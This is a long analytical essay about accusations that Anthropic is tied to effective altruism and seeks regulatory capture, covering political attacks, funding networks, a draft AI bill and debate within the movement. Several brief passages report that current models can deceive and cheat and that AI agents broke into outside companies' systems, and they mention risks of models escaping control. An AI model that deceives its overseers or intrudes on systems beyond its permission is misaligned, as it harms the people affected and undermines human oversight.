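In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the firms it is supposed to restrain. Sacks also held Anthropic "principally responsible" for a rush of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

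Sacks was replying to a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who called the attack "perplexing". Anthropic had been the only major AI company to publicly support SB 53, a California law that requires transparency from AI developers and protects whistleblowers. Clark said the company would have preferred a single federal standard, and that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit the whole industry, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman sided with Anthropic, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

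This argument doesn't depend on effective altruism, since any large company might welcome rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Vice President JD Vance suggested much the same about AI companies in general, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, and the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes the case against Amodei on commercial grounds. Critics who bring in effective altruism make a broader charge, that charities, evaluators and journalists are working on Anthropic's behalf.

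Sacks left his government post in May 2026 but still co-chairs Trump's science council and has direct access to the president, according to *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026). In an online post on 13 September, the day after Amodei called for slower frontier development, Sacks told him and OpenAI's Sam Altman to "go ahead". He argued that their companies had a duopoly at the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission. If they didn't, he said, people would know that the call for rules was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprints the post.

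The next day Sacks gave CBS News an interview that outlets quoted differently. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes him as saying that if developers in general can't make their products safe, "they should step aside for people who can do that". Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* reports that he was addressing Amodei, telling him to either set out a way to make his company's models safe or "step aside" for another leader. Sacks said it made no sense to run a frontier company while believing that frontier AI would end humanity.

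Many effective altruists ask Amodei the same question. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and he doesn't say that disaster is certain.

Sacks's advice to slow down voluntarily is also hard to reconcile with what he says about China. He told CBS News that if American developers paused, Chinese ones would "race ahead". A company that slows down alone could likewise be overtaken by its competitors, which is one reason to want rules that bind all of them.

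Sacks is himself a venture capitalist with a long record of technology investments, as Gizmodo pointed out when he first made the charge. Basu reports that he has also endorsed a political operation of more than $100 million that will punish candidates who favour tougher AI rules. If a financial interest makes Anthropic's views on regulation suspect, it makes his suspect too, so it is more useful to examine the rules themselves.

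### The memo on "the Anthropic knot"

In September 2026 a memo attacking effective altruism began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported on 24 September, in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, that a political adviser to Trump had written it. They didn't name the adviser, who does not work for the White House, so calling it a "White House memo" is misleading.

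The memo's author claims that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The author names Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela among the people who "built the [EA] network". Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky, used to run Open Philanthropy. The author calls these ties "The Anthropic knot". The memo also covers abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds", but the author does not directly connect any of them to Dario Amodei.

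Amodei has family ties to the movement and signed the pledge early, but other people founded and ran its organisations. The description of a movement builder fits Karnofsky much better.

The line about foreigners is hostile but partly fair, since Peter Singer's founding argument implies that a stranger abroad matters as much as a neighbour. The "shrimp over families" line is unfair, because respondents to the 2024 survey wanted to give more of the movement's resources to people alive now than to animals of all kinds, and the long-term work they favoured includes preventing catastrophes that would kill people alive today.

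Curi and Caputo drew on earlier interviews for Anthropic's side. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology", and her brother Dario has also told interviewers that he isn't a member of the movement. Rejecting the label doesn't change the facts of the marriage or the old pledge.

People around Trump told Curi and Caputo that his surrogates saw Amodei as an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on AI safety. So the memo is better evidence of how Amodei's opponents planned to campaign than of how effective altruism works. But not all the hostility is partisan, since a Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" and "dangerous".

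### How the Pentagon brought in effective altruism

The Defense Department had been in a dispute with Anthropic over how the military could use Claude. In March 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said he didn't want Lockheed Martin designing weapons with a model whose "policy bias" came from the company's "constitution, their culture, their people" (Albergotti, 2026, *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job*). He was objecting to any supplier whose values might affect its model's output, and this objection did not depend on effective altruism.

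By September he was tracing the push for AI safety to "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). That week the department posted its slogan about Americanism, which *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes as part of an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruism of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to "strong arm the United States military into submission".

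Anthropic did resist some uses of its models, including surveillance. Hegseth attributed this to effective altruism, but that is his interpretation. Effective altruism concentrates on poverty, animals and global catastrophes, so mass surveillance is not a typical concern of the movement, and people outside it also object to mass surveillance. Albergotti mentions a law professor, Kimberly Wehle, who defended some of Amodei's claims on constitutional grounds.

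### From shared funders to a coordinated lobby

Critics who say that Anthropic and the effective altruism movement lobby together rely heavily on the resignation of Jacob Coxon, the researcher who accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. *Follow the Power*, from Alexander Muse's partisan newsletter Amuse on X, sets out the evidence in most detail. The Wall Street Journal's story appeared about 18 minutes before Coxon announced his resignation, so somebody must have briefed the paper. The first three people to share his post with a comment did so within 15 minutes, and all worked for groups that campaign on or research AI risk: Encode AI, the AI Policy Network and the AI Futures Project.

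Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, is associated with the Survival and Flourishing Fund. According to Muse, the fund's recommendations for 2025 included over $2 million for the AI Futures Project, $1.635 million for the AI Policy Institute and $516,000 for Encode AI. Muse doesn't explain how the AI Policy Institute is related to the AI Policy Network. Coxon himself received a scholarship of roughly $20,000 in 2022 from a programme of Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz's foundation.

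This is decent evidence that Coxon's warning spread through an existing network of people with funders in common, but it doesn't show that Tallinn or Anthropic organised anything. Muse concedes that "No document shows Tallinn directing a post", and Coxon has said he worked alone. People who campaign on AI risk for a living would probably have shared news of such a resignation within minutes, whoever paid their salaries.

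It would also have been an odd way for an investor to protect his shares, because Coxon was attacking Anthropic ten weeks before it went public. Senator Bernie Sanders cited him in support of legislation to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, the work that Anthropic's valuation depends on. But Tallinn's investment and his grants both make sense if he believes that AI could kill everyone.

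The columnist Erick Erickson treats the shared funding as a sign of capture in Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). He writes that the people who own Anthropic also fund the movement that demands its regulation. Erickson discloses that Claude wrote nearly all of the column, which wrongly identifies Moskovitz as the lead investor in Anthropic's Series A. That error makes Coxon's scholarship appear to come from the company's main founding investor. "The people who own Anthropic" also poorly describes early backers who now hold a small part of it.

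Other critics point to journalism. *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026) reports that Moskovitz helps to fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has placed fellows at the Guardian and Fast Company. Readers should know who pays for the coverage they read, but Wilcox would need examples of stories that changed because of the money to show that it helped Anthropic.

Sacks makes a similar claim about METR, a nonprofit that tests what frontier models can do. Amodei had named METR as the kind of group that should have staff working inside AI companies. Sacks called it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", but his post didn't identify a grant or a person. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) goes much further. It says the institutions that would carry out such regulation are "directly controlled by Anthropic, its investors, its founders" and others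 close to them, though it later calls the auditors "legally separate" from the company.

Friendship can make evaluators lenient even when the company doesn't control them. That is a good reason to require evaluators to disclose their funding and past jobs, and to let someone other than the company choose them. The same reasoning applies to evaluators with no ties to effective altruism.

### Who would gain from the rules

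Finally, critics have to show that the rules Anthropic wants would help Anthropic. Erickson argues that audits are a fixed cost. If complying with a law cost a hypothetical $10 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 20%. Erickson compares this with the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new trunk carrier.

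Muse thinks companies that release open models would suffer most. Anyone can download an open model, so its developer can't recall it or monitor how people use it. A law that required developers to do either would exclude open models without mentioning them. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would then face fewer cheap competitors.

According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic replies that the laws it has supported exempt smaller developers. Amodei wrote in August 2026 that equating regulation with capture was "an overly simplified picture of the world", since many people see regulation as a restraint on corporate power. In November he added that the regulation Anthropic had supported applied "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies".

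In a reply reproduced by Hot Air, Sacks said that sample legislation from Anthropic defined a frontier model as one trained with 10^25 FLOPs, or ten trillion trillion arithmetic operations. California and New York had set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26, and the latest frontier models take about 10^27, a hundred times Anthropic's threshold. On those figures, the bill could cover companies well behind the frontier unless it exempted them in some other way, and covering them would be hard to reconcile with Amodei's description. The number may be out of date rather than meant to trap competitors, since Sacks himself says that it comes from an old EU definition.

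Critics on the left made the opposite complaint about Anthropic's draft bill. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge. AI companies could pay their own evaluators if the payment didn't depend on the result, and the bill would override some state laws, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

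Sacks and Mother Jones could both be right, because a law can require paperwork from many companies and still almost never stop a dangerous model. Large AI companies could easily tolerate such a law.

Some of the harshest criticism of Anthropic's draft bill came from people who fear AI most. Zvi, who writes about AI safety and wants much stronger controls, called the terms unacceptable in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and thought that Anthropic seemed to be putting its "business interests" first. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that the damage threshold came from California law and that the draft could be improved. He also said Anthropic was still working out how to keep companies from shopping around for a lenient evaluator. By December, Amodei was opposing any broad override of state laws, as Zvi acknowledged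 in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

The draft bill is fairly good evidence for regulatory capture, because a company wrote rules for its own industry that would seldom restrict it. It is also evidence against a coordinated lobby. If Anthropic and the people who campaign on AI risk were one project, they would presumably have agreed on the bill before it leaked. Critics can't easily use the bill to support both charges, because signs that it serves the company's interests make it look less like the work of the AI safety movement.

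Anthropic has captured very little so far. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have met with "a chilly reception" outside the company.

### Fear of AI outside the movement

The theory that effective altruists manufactured the fear of AI does not easily explain why so many other people share that fear. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a bill that would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Senators from both parties have been drafting another. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Hot Air itself notes that China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which no one attributes to effective altruists, warns about AI that speeds up its own improvement.

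The Trump administration, too, was worried for a while about Anthropic's Mythos model. Basu reports that in May 2026 White House officials were alarmed enough to consider reviewing frontier models before release. Trump weakened the plan after Sacks and industry leaders objected to a 90-day wait.

Critics could reply that widespread fear is exactly what a successful campaign would produce. They would have a point about the early years, when the movement paid for much of the research and advocacy on AI risk. But by 2026 people had other reasons to worry. AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems that summer, and legislators could learn about it from the news rather than from groups the movement funded.

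Some opponents treat fear of AI as ideological, whoever holds it. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, has compared the obsession with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, according to *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026). Unlike claims about grants and draft bills, this comparison can't be checked against evidence.

### The criticism from the left

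Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, published the best-known version of the left's argument in 2024. They coined the term TESCREAL for a group of overlapping ideologies that includes transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They traced these ideas to eugenics and argued that they had led to a race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost anything a person can. In their view, companies in that race build systems that harm marginalised people, and use the language of safety and benefit to humanity to avoid accountability.

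Torres and Gebru thought that the people who promise paradise from AI and the people who warn of extinction share a belief in its enormous power, and that this belief attracts money to the companies. They were therefore not accusing effective altruists of wanting to stop AI. Anthropic fits their description well, since its founders both promise great benefits and warn of extinction. That doesn't make the warning false, since a company could profit from a real danger.

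More recent critics on the left have focused on who should hold power. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race and was preparing to go public while boasting of a $30 trillion market. He objects to letting the industry police itself. He is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is sincere, which makes his argument harder to answer than one that depends on a secret motive.

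Mother Jones gives an example of how a focus on catastrophe can leave out present harm. Under Anthropic's draft, AI-enabled fraud would not be grounds for blocking a model, however many people lost their savings, because it isn't one of the three listed risks. Cimino replies that the draft leaves child protection, whistleblower laws and ordinary liability to the states. Victims might still be able to sue, but regulators could not block the model over the fraud.

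In survey experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether talk of extinction distracts the public from AI's immediate harms. The experiments involved more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, but the experiments didn't measure what legislators, who have limited time, choose to work on.

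### How the press words the link

Reporters are most reliable when they name a particular person and tie. The Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times counted Anthropic employees who had signed the 10% Pledge, a count readers can check against a public list. The Associated Press reported where Moskovitz and Tuna had moved their shares. Wired quoted Daniela Amodei on whether she accepted the label "effective altruist." Reporters can do all of this without deciding whether Anthropic itself is effective altruist.

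Summaries and opinion pieces are less consistent.

| Source | Wording | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The Standard | Amodei's "personal and professional circle is entwined with" effective altruism | Accurate. It describes the people around him and also reports that he says he is not part of it. |
| Scribner | Deep ties among Anthropic's "early staff and funders" | Accurate. "Early" matters, because nearly all the later money came from commercial investors. |
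| Yáñez-Richards | Effective altruist donors financed Anthropic's birth, since many of its founders had ties to the philosophy | Roughly right about the first round, though outsiders invested too. The reason given is a guess. |
| Wilcox | The "left-wing ideology" of effective altruism | Misleading. About 70% of survey respondents lean left, but the idea of giving effectively does not depend on party. |
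| Hot Air | Bankman-Fried "ran Anthropic's fundraising in one round" | Wrong. He invested in the company and did not work for it. |

The error about Bankman-Fried probably comes from financial jargon. To "lead" a funding round means to be its main investor and usually negotiate its terms, but readers new to the phrase could easily think it means managing the company's fundraising. Reporters could avoid the confusion by calling him the round's largest investor.

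## Anthropic's answer that it is not an effective altruist company

Anthropic's leaders have said little in public about effective altruism, mostly that the name doesn't fit them. Their best-known remarks appeared in Wired in March 2025. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, said she was "not the expert on effective altruism", didn't identify with the terminology and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character, said she had definitely met effective altruists at Anthropic, but that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization or anything". People in the movement argued about these remarks at length.

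Dario Amodei also says he is not part of the movement, The Standard reported in October 2026. He still defends some of what it stands for. In a January 2026 essay, he criticised rich people, especially in tech, for the "cynical and nihilistic" belief that philanthropy is bound to be fraudulent or useless. He wrote that efforts such as the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, the US government's HIV programme, had saved tens of millions of lives. Effective altruists would agree, but so would most public health officials. He doesn't mention the movement in the passages quoted in NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*.

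The prospectus of October 2026 states the company's purpose more formally. Its "Company Purpose" is to develop advanced AI for the benefit of humanity, and the phrase appears 42 times in 318 pages, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The founders' letter describes Anthropic as "a deeply values-driven organization", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The programmer Willison (2026) compared the company's older incorporation papers. In the earliest, from 2021, Anthropic promised to develop AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions have "the long term benefit of humanity" instead. Longtermists would probably prefer the later wording, but it is hardly distinctive, since OpenAI, which few people call an effective altruist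 company, also set out to benefit humanity.

### The case for believing the company

Effective altruists compare causes and move their money to whichever does the most good. If a charity's staff learned that bed nets saved more lives per dollar than their own programme, they should in principle close it and let the donors buy nets. One commenter on the movement's online forum pointed out that a private company can't behave like this. Anthropic's directors have duties to investors and to a stated public purpose concerning AI, so they could not switch the company to fighting malaria if they decided that was the better cause.

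This argument would also exclude the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys nets whatever the comparison shows. That seems right, because although effective altruists fund the foundation, their money doesn't make it part of the movement, any more than a grant from Catholic donors makes a hospital Catholic.

The make-up of the staff also supports the company's answer. About 1% of employees are known to have signed the 10% Pledge, and even a generous guess leaves nine in ten outside the movement. The commenter who made the point about private companies also distinguished a company that happens to employ many Mormons from one that calls itself Mormon, and Anthropic would at most be the first kind.

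Anthropic also depends on its customers. The Los Angeles Times reported that its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. Presumably few of those customers care about its president's views on effective altruism. If they wanted something that effective altruists disliked, the company would have a strong reason to sell it.

The argument that Anthropic answers to its shareholders is less convincing. Each share sold to the public carries one vote, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, but the founders' special share outweighs them all on most matters. The Los Angeles Times concluded that public shareholders would have "zero voice" in running the company, though they can sell their shares, which might lower the price. So this argument separates Anthropic from effective altruism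 only if the founders are separate from it, which is the point in dispute.

Worrying about AI doesn't make someone an effective altruist either, since a majority of Americans see at least a moderate risk that it will destroy humanity. People who signed the pledge may also have changed their minds since. The 46th person to sign it, three places after Dario Amodei, later complained that the movement had become too stupid for him, and nobody would still count him as an effective altruist because of that signature.

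### The charge of evasion

At the end of March 2025, a member of the movement's forum accused Anthropic of not being candid about its connection to effective altruism. The accusation rested mainly on the pledges, careers, early investors and family ties already described, and on the backgrounds of the trustees who can elect most of the board. The author also cited three smaller points. Daniela Amodei had said on a podcast that her brother was "a very early GiveWell fan", in about 2007 or 2008. Anthropic had hired someone to lead work on the welfare of AI models, a subject that the author said few people outside effective altruist circles discussed. And the first of the company's stated values was to make decisions that "maximize positive outcomes for humanity in the long run".

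Of the three, the statement of values is the best evidence of shared ideas, because it comes close to a definition of effective altruism with a longtermist slant. The job in model welfare is weaker evidence. Anthropic's co-founder Christopher Olah has also met religious leaders to ask whether AI models might be conscious, according to The Catholic Herald's *The machine in the garden*, so the company's interest in the question isn't limited to effective altruism.

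A commenter then found the website for Daniela Amodei's 2017 wedding to Holden Karnofsky. The couple had written there that they were "both excited about effective altruism" and explained what it was.

The accuser didn't want Anthropic to call itself an effective altruist organisation, and thought it would have been enough for the company to say that "many people at Anthropic are motivated by EA principles".

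### False statements and misleading ones

It is hard to show that any of the statements was a lie. "Not the expert" is true of nearly everyone if "the expert" means the person to ask, and being married to an expert does not make someone an expert. But the woman who said it had explained effective altruism to her wedding guests, and her husband co-founded two of the movement's main institutions, so she knew far more about it than her answer suggested.

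When she said she doesn't identify with the terminology, she was describing how she saw herself in 2025, which a website from 2017 can't disprove. Calling the term "outdated" is an opinion, though an odd one, since the Centre for Effective Altruism was still operating under that name.

Askell's answer is defensible if by "theme" she meant a principle that Anthropic organises its work around, but doubtful if she meant something a new employee would notice, given how many of her colleagues later registered for the movement's conference in San Francisco. She was open about her own ties to the movement and displayed her membership of Giving What We Can on her personal website.

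Read alone, Askell's quotation is misleading, even if nothing in it is false. According to the forum post, a person who read only her words would imagine a company like Google, where one might occasionally meet an effective altruist in the cafeteria. But Wired's readers had more to go on. The journalist had already described the early investors' links to the movement, and beside the quotations mentioned Karnofsky and noted that Askell was formerly married to William MacAskill. A careful reader probably finished the article with roughly the right idea, thanks more to the journalist than to the people interviewed.

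The author's further claim, that Anthropic had made "a communications decision" to distance itself, has less support. Wired didn't print the questions, and it chose which words to quote. Another commenter complained that two short remarks aren't much of a pattern. An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist conceded that the quotations gave "a pretty misleading picture" in isolation, but added that it is very hard to come out well when a journalist is looking for the most damning thing you have ever said. Dario Amodei's denials make a shared company line somewhat more likely, but he would also have made them if he had left the movement, or had never thought that signing a pledge meant joining one.

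### What the company owes the public

Several commenters thought the wedding website was nobody's business, in which case even a misleading answer would matter little. One said that quoting it would be "a low blow" in any circle they knew. They added that people they had wanted to hire for leadership jobs in the movement had declined because they didn't want strangers criticising their private lives on the forum. Others answered that a page written for many guests, with no request for secrecy, is not very private, and that the president of a frontier company has too much power to keep her opinion of effective altruism to herself.

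The second group has the better argument about ties but not about beliefs. Officials deciding how to regulate Anthropic have good reason to ask who funded it, whom its leaders are related to and where their donations will go, because any of these could affect a decision. They don't need to know whether Daniela Amodei considers herself an effective altruist. Open Philanthropy's disclosures about its 2017 OpenAI grant roughly met this standard.

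Another argument is that Anthropic owes the movement some credit. Effective altruists supplied early money, staff and ideas, and one commenter thought that if everyone who benefited kept quiet about it, too few people would support the movement's shared institutions. Others replied that Anthropic gives a great deal back through its safety research and its founders' promised donations. This debt is to the movement and not to the public, so the company can reasonably decide for itself how to acknowledge it.

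The remarks also made critics worry that if executives are evasive about facts anyone can look up, they may be evasive about a dangerous model, which outsiders can't check so easily. One commenter thought this read too much into ordinary corporate speech, because nearly every executive of a large company talks like that, so the remarks reveal very little about the executive who made them.

That reply would work better for an ordinary company. In its prospectus Anthropic claims a "different approach from that of a typical company", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Its public shareholders can't outvote the founders, so they have to rely on the founders' good intentions. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the company wanted to claim a big mission while sounding "as much as possible like a normal company". It is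 reasonable to expect more candour from people who ask for more trust, but two sentences in a magazine are weak evidence that they can't be trusted at all.

### Fraud, politics and the "EA-adjacent"

Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud gave everyone connected with effective altruism a reason to avoid the name. Other effective altruists at his companies were also involved, which made it harder to blame him alone. Time later reported that some of the movement's leaders had heard warnings about him before the collapse. Dagens PS calls the outcome a serious credibility problem for the movement.

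The embarrassment was greater for Anthropic because FTX had been its largest early investor. Any executive who accepted the label could expect to be asked about Bankman-Fried. Comparisons with FTX have continued since it stopped being a shareholder. Madata's *Η Anthropic, η «υπόσχεση του 10%» και ο Αποτελεσματικός Αλτρουισμός* says that the enormous sums Anthropic's people have promised to charity have led to comparisons with the FTX scandal.

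It is unclear how many outsiders think badly of the movement. One commenter guessed that at most a fifth of people in tech had even heard of it, and that those who had rarely gave it much thought. Another expected the share who had heard of it to be a fair bit higher among people who work on AI in Silicon Valley, and said many of them believe that OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023 for effective altruist reasons. The commenter thought this belief was false, but it would give an AI executive another reason to avoid the name.

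Many people who share the movement's ideas, or even work for its organisations, now call themselves "EA-adjacent". One explanation within the movement is that the habit is a kind of trauma left by FTX. On this view, effective altruism was the centre of these people's lives, so they felt they should have prevented the fraud and assumed that strangers blamed them for it. They use the label to avoid that blame, although they couldn't have prevented the fraud and most strangers had never connected them with it.

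FTX can't be the whole explanation, because people working on the movement's causes in Britain often avoided the label before 2020. Some effective altruists have also long argued that effective altruism is a question, not an identity. Others want to seem impartial. A researcher who warns about AI may fear that she will sound less credible if she belongs to a movement known for such warnings, just as a Yankees fan sounds less credible when he predicts that the Yankees will win.

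Some people find the name "effective altruist" too broad. One commenter compared them to a liberal Episcopalian talking to someone who knows only Mormons. Calling himself "Christian" would be accurate but would mislead the listener. The comparison fits Anthropic fairly well, because many effective altruists still debate whether anyone should try to build AI that outperforms people, while Anthropic's staff have settled the question for themselves by working there. An Anthropic executive could accept most of the movement's principles and still dislike a label that suggests she might oppose her own company.

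People may not know their own motives. One forum member who sometimes says "EA-adjacent" listed possible reasons for doing so, including job prospects, being more persuasive and the movement's low status, and admitted that it was tempting to settle on the most flattering. It would therefore be rash to say which motive explains Daniela Amodei's change between 2017 and 2025. During that time she co-founded Anthropic, FTX collapsed, and many effective altruists began to criticise what Anthropic was doing.

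Politics has since given Anthropic another reason to avoid the label. David Sacks first accused the company of fear-mongering in October 2025, about seven months after the Wired article, so his attack can't explain what the magazine quoted, but it helps explain why nobody at Anthropic has wanted to take the label back. By the autumn of 2026, President Trump had dismissed catastrophic warnings about AI as a sham, and official Defense Department accounts were spreading a slogan against effective altruism, according to La Opinión's *Detrás del temor a la IA en Silicon Valley hay una filosofía* (2026). A company that wants government contracts, or at least wants to avoid government retaliation, would be unwise to present itself as the movement's representative.

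### Whether keeping a distance works

Many people who write about the connection remain unpersuaded by Anthropic's denials. A memo that circulated in the White House in September 2026 named both Amodei siblings, although Daniela had rejected the effective altruist label in print eighteen months earlier. Dagens PS says the movement's way of thinking has become part of Anthropic's identity, and Madata says it guides what the company's executives do. The Catholic Herald presents Olah's meetings with religious leaders as a reminder to "the effective altruists" that declaring good intentions is not the same as doing good.

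A denial can give journalists a way into the story. An AFP article in The Standard opens with Dario Amodei's statement that he isn't part of the effective altruism movement, then describes, in a sentence beginning with "But", how closely his circle is entwined with it. La Opinión used the same opening in Spanish. An executive who had said "I used to be involved, and several of my colleagues still are" would have left journalists less to uncover.

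These examples can't show that distancing increases suspicion. Journalists who write about Anthropic and effective altruism already find the connection interesting, while people who accepted the denial, or never heard the question, have no reason to write about it. Anthropic's sales grew more than thirteenfold in the year after the first half of 2025, so its customers evidently weren't deterred, perhaps because the denials worked or because they never cared.

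Openness would also carry risks. If the company admitted that "many people at Anthropic are motivated by EA principles", Sacks and others would certainly quote it and probably leave out whatever came after it. One commenter who defended the company guessed that claiming the label accounts for at least 80% of what makes an organisation effective altruist in the eyes of the public. If that is even roughly right, executives have good reason to refuse the label. But they can refuse it and still acknowledge the ties, and critics on the forum objected most to their failure to do so.

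The actions of the movement's own members may persuade outsiders more than an executive's statements to a magazine. Nine days after Anthropic's shares began trading, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described "an acrimonious split with the safety movement that helped create it". A public quarrel is better evidence of separation than a denial, because the company can issue a denial without losing valuable allies.

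## Effective altruists who support Anthropic and those who oppose it

Effective altruists who argue about Anthropic usually agree that advanced AI could kill everyone, but disagree about whether the company makes that more or less likely. Nobody knows how many hold each view, but people with long experience of AI safety are on each side.

### The case for a careful frontier company

Supporters assume that other companies will build frontier AI whatever effective altruists do. Google, OpenAI and several Chinese companies have the money and the researchers. On this view, safety-minded people who stay out give up their influence without much delaying the technology. The assumption would be false if governments could agree to stop the race, or if other companies were moving fast partly to keep up with Anthropic.

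Supporters also argue that safety researchers need the strongest models. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that its most serious worries might arise only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods don't work on small models at all. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares work on aligning 2023's models (getting them to pursue the aims their developers intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those failures directly. But outside researchers would not need a frontier company of their own if they could get good enough access to other companies' models.

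Amodei puts most weight on the example Anthropic sets. In what he calls the "Race to the Top", a company shows that careful practices are compatible with commercial success, and its competitors copy them. For example, when people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

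Rivals have also copied Anthropic publicly. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published policies similar to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy after it appeared in 2023. When Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let in independent evaluators, OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This part of the case would fail if rivals copied only measures that required little sacrifice or that they would have adopted anyway. Zvi adds that people who want a job at Anthropic may praise whatever the company is known for, which could give its rivals a false idea of what attracts good staff.

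Holden Karnofsky thinks a company could reduce the risk a good deal through measures that hardly slow it down. Anthropic can work out how to use these measures on a real product, and competitors that care only a little about safety may then adopt them because doing so takes little time or effort. Filters that stop a model from helping to make biological weapons are a plausible example. His argument is weaker if the worst dangers, such as losing control of a system much smarter than people, can be reduced only by going slower.

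A frontier company can also hire many safety researchers and pay for the computing power they need. Whether hiring them makes AI safer depends on what they would have done otherwise. It does if they would have worked on improving online advertising, but it may do the opposite if they would have worked for a regulator.

Finally, supporters expect officials to take a company that builds AI models more seriously than a charity that only warns about them. That seems right in general, but Anthropic's warnings have made it powerful enemies in Washington, who dismiss what it says mainly because it has a commercial interest in regulation.

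### Why opponents think the company adds to the danger

Opponents answer that another strong competitor makes every company go faster. When Anthropic releases a better model, OpenAI and Google have to respond or lose customers, which in turn puts pressure on Anthropic. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". The effect may be growing, because companies now use their models to develop the next ones. In November 2026 METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

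One critic argued on the movement's forum in 2025 that Anthropic's founders began speeding up AI before they started the company. Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT. Four of the seven founders co-wrote a 2020 paper on "scaling laws", which showed that language models improve predictably as developers add data, computing power and parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The critic thinks that researchers who wanted more time for safety would not have published what amounts to instructions for speeding up AI.

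The critic disputes all the reasons people at OpenAI gave for building larger models. Some thought another company would soon have built them anyway. But Google had invented the underlying technique, and its executives declined to invest heavily in it until ChatGPT alarmed them. Amodei hoped getting ahead would give his team time to make the models safe before release, but OpenAI was offering commercial access to GPT-3 by June 2020.

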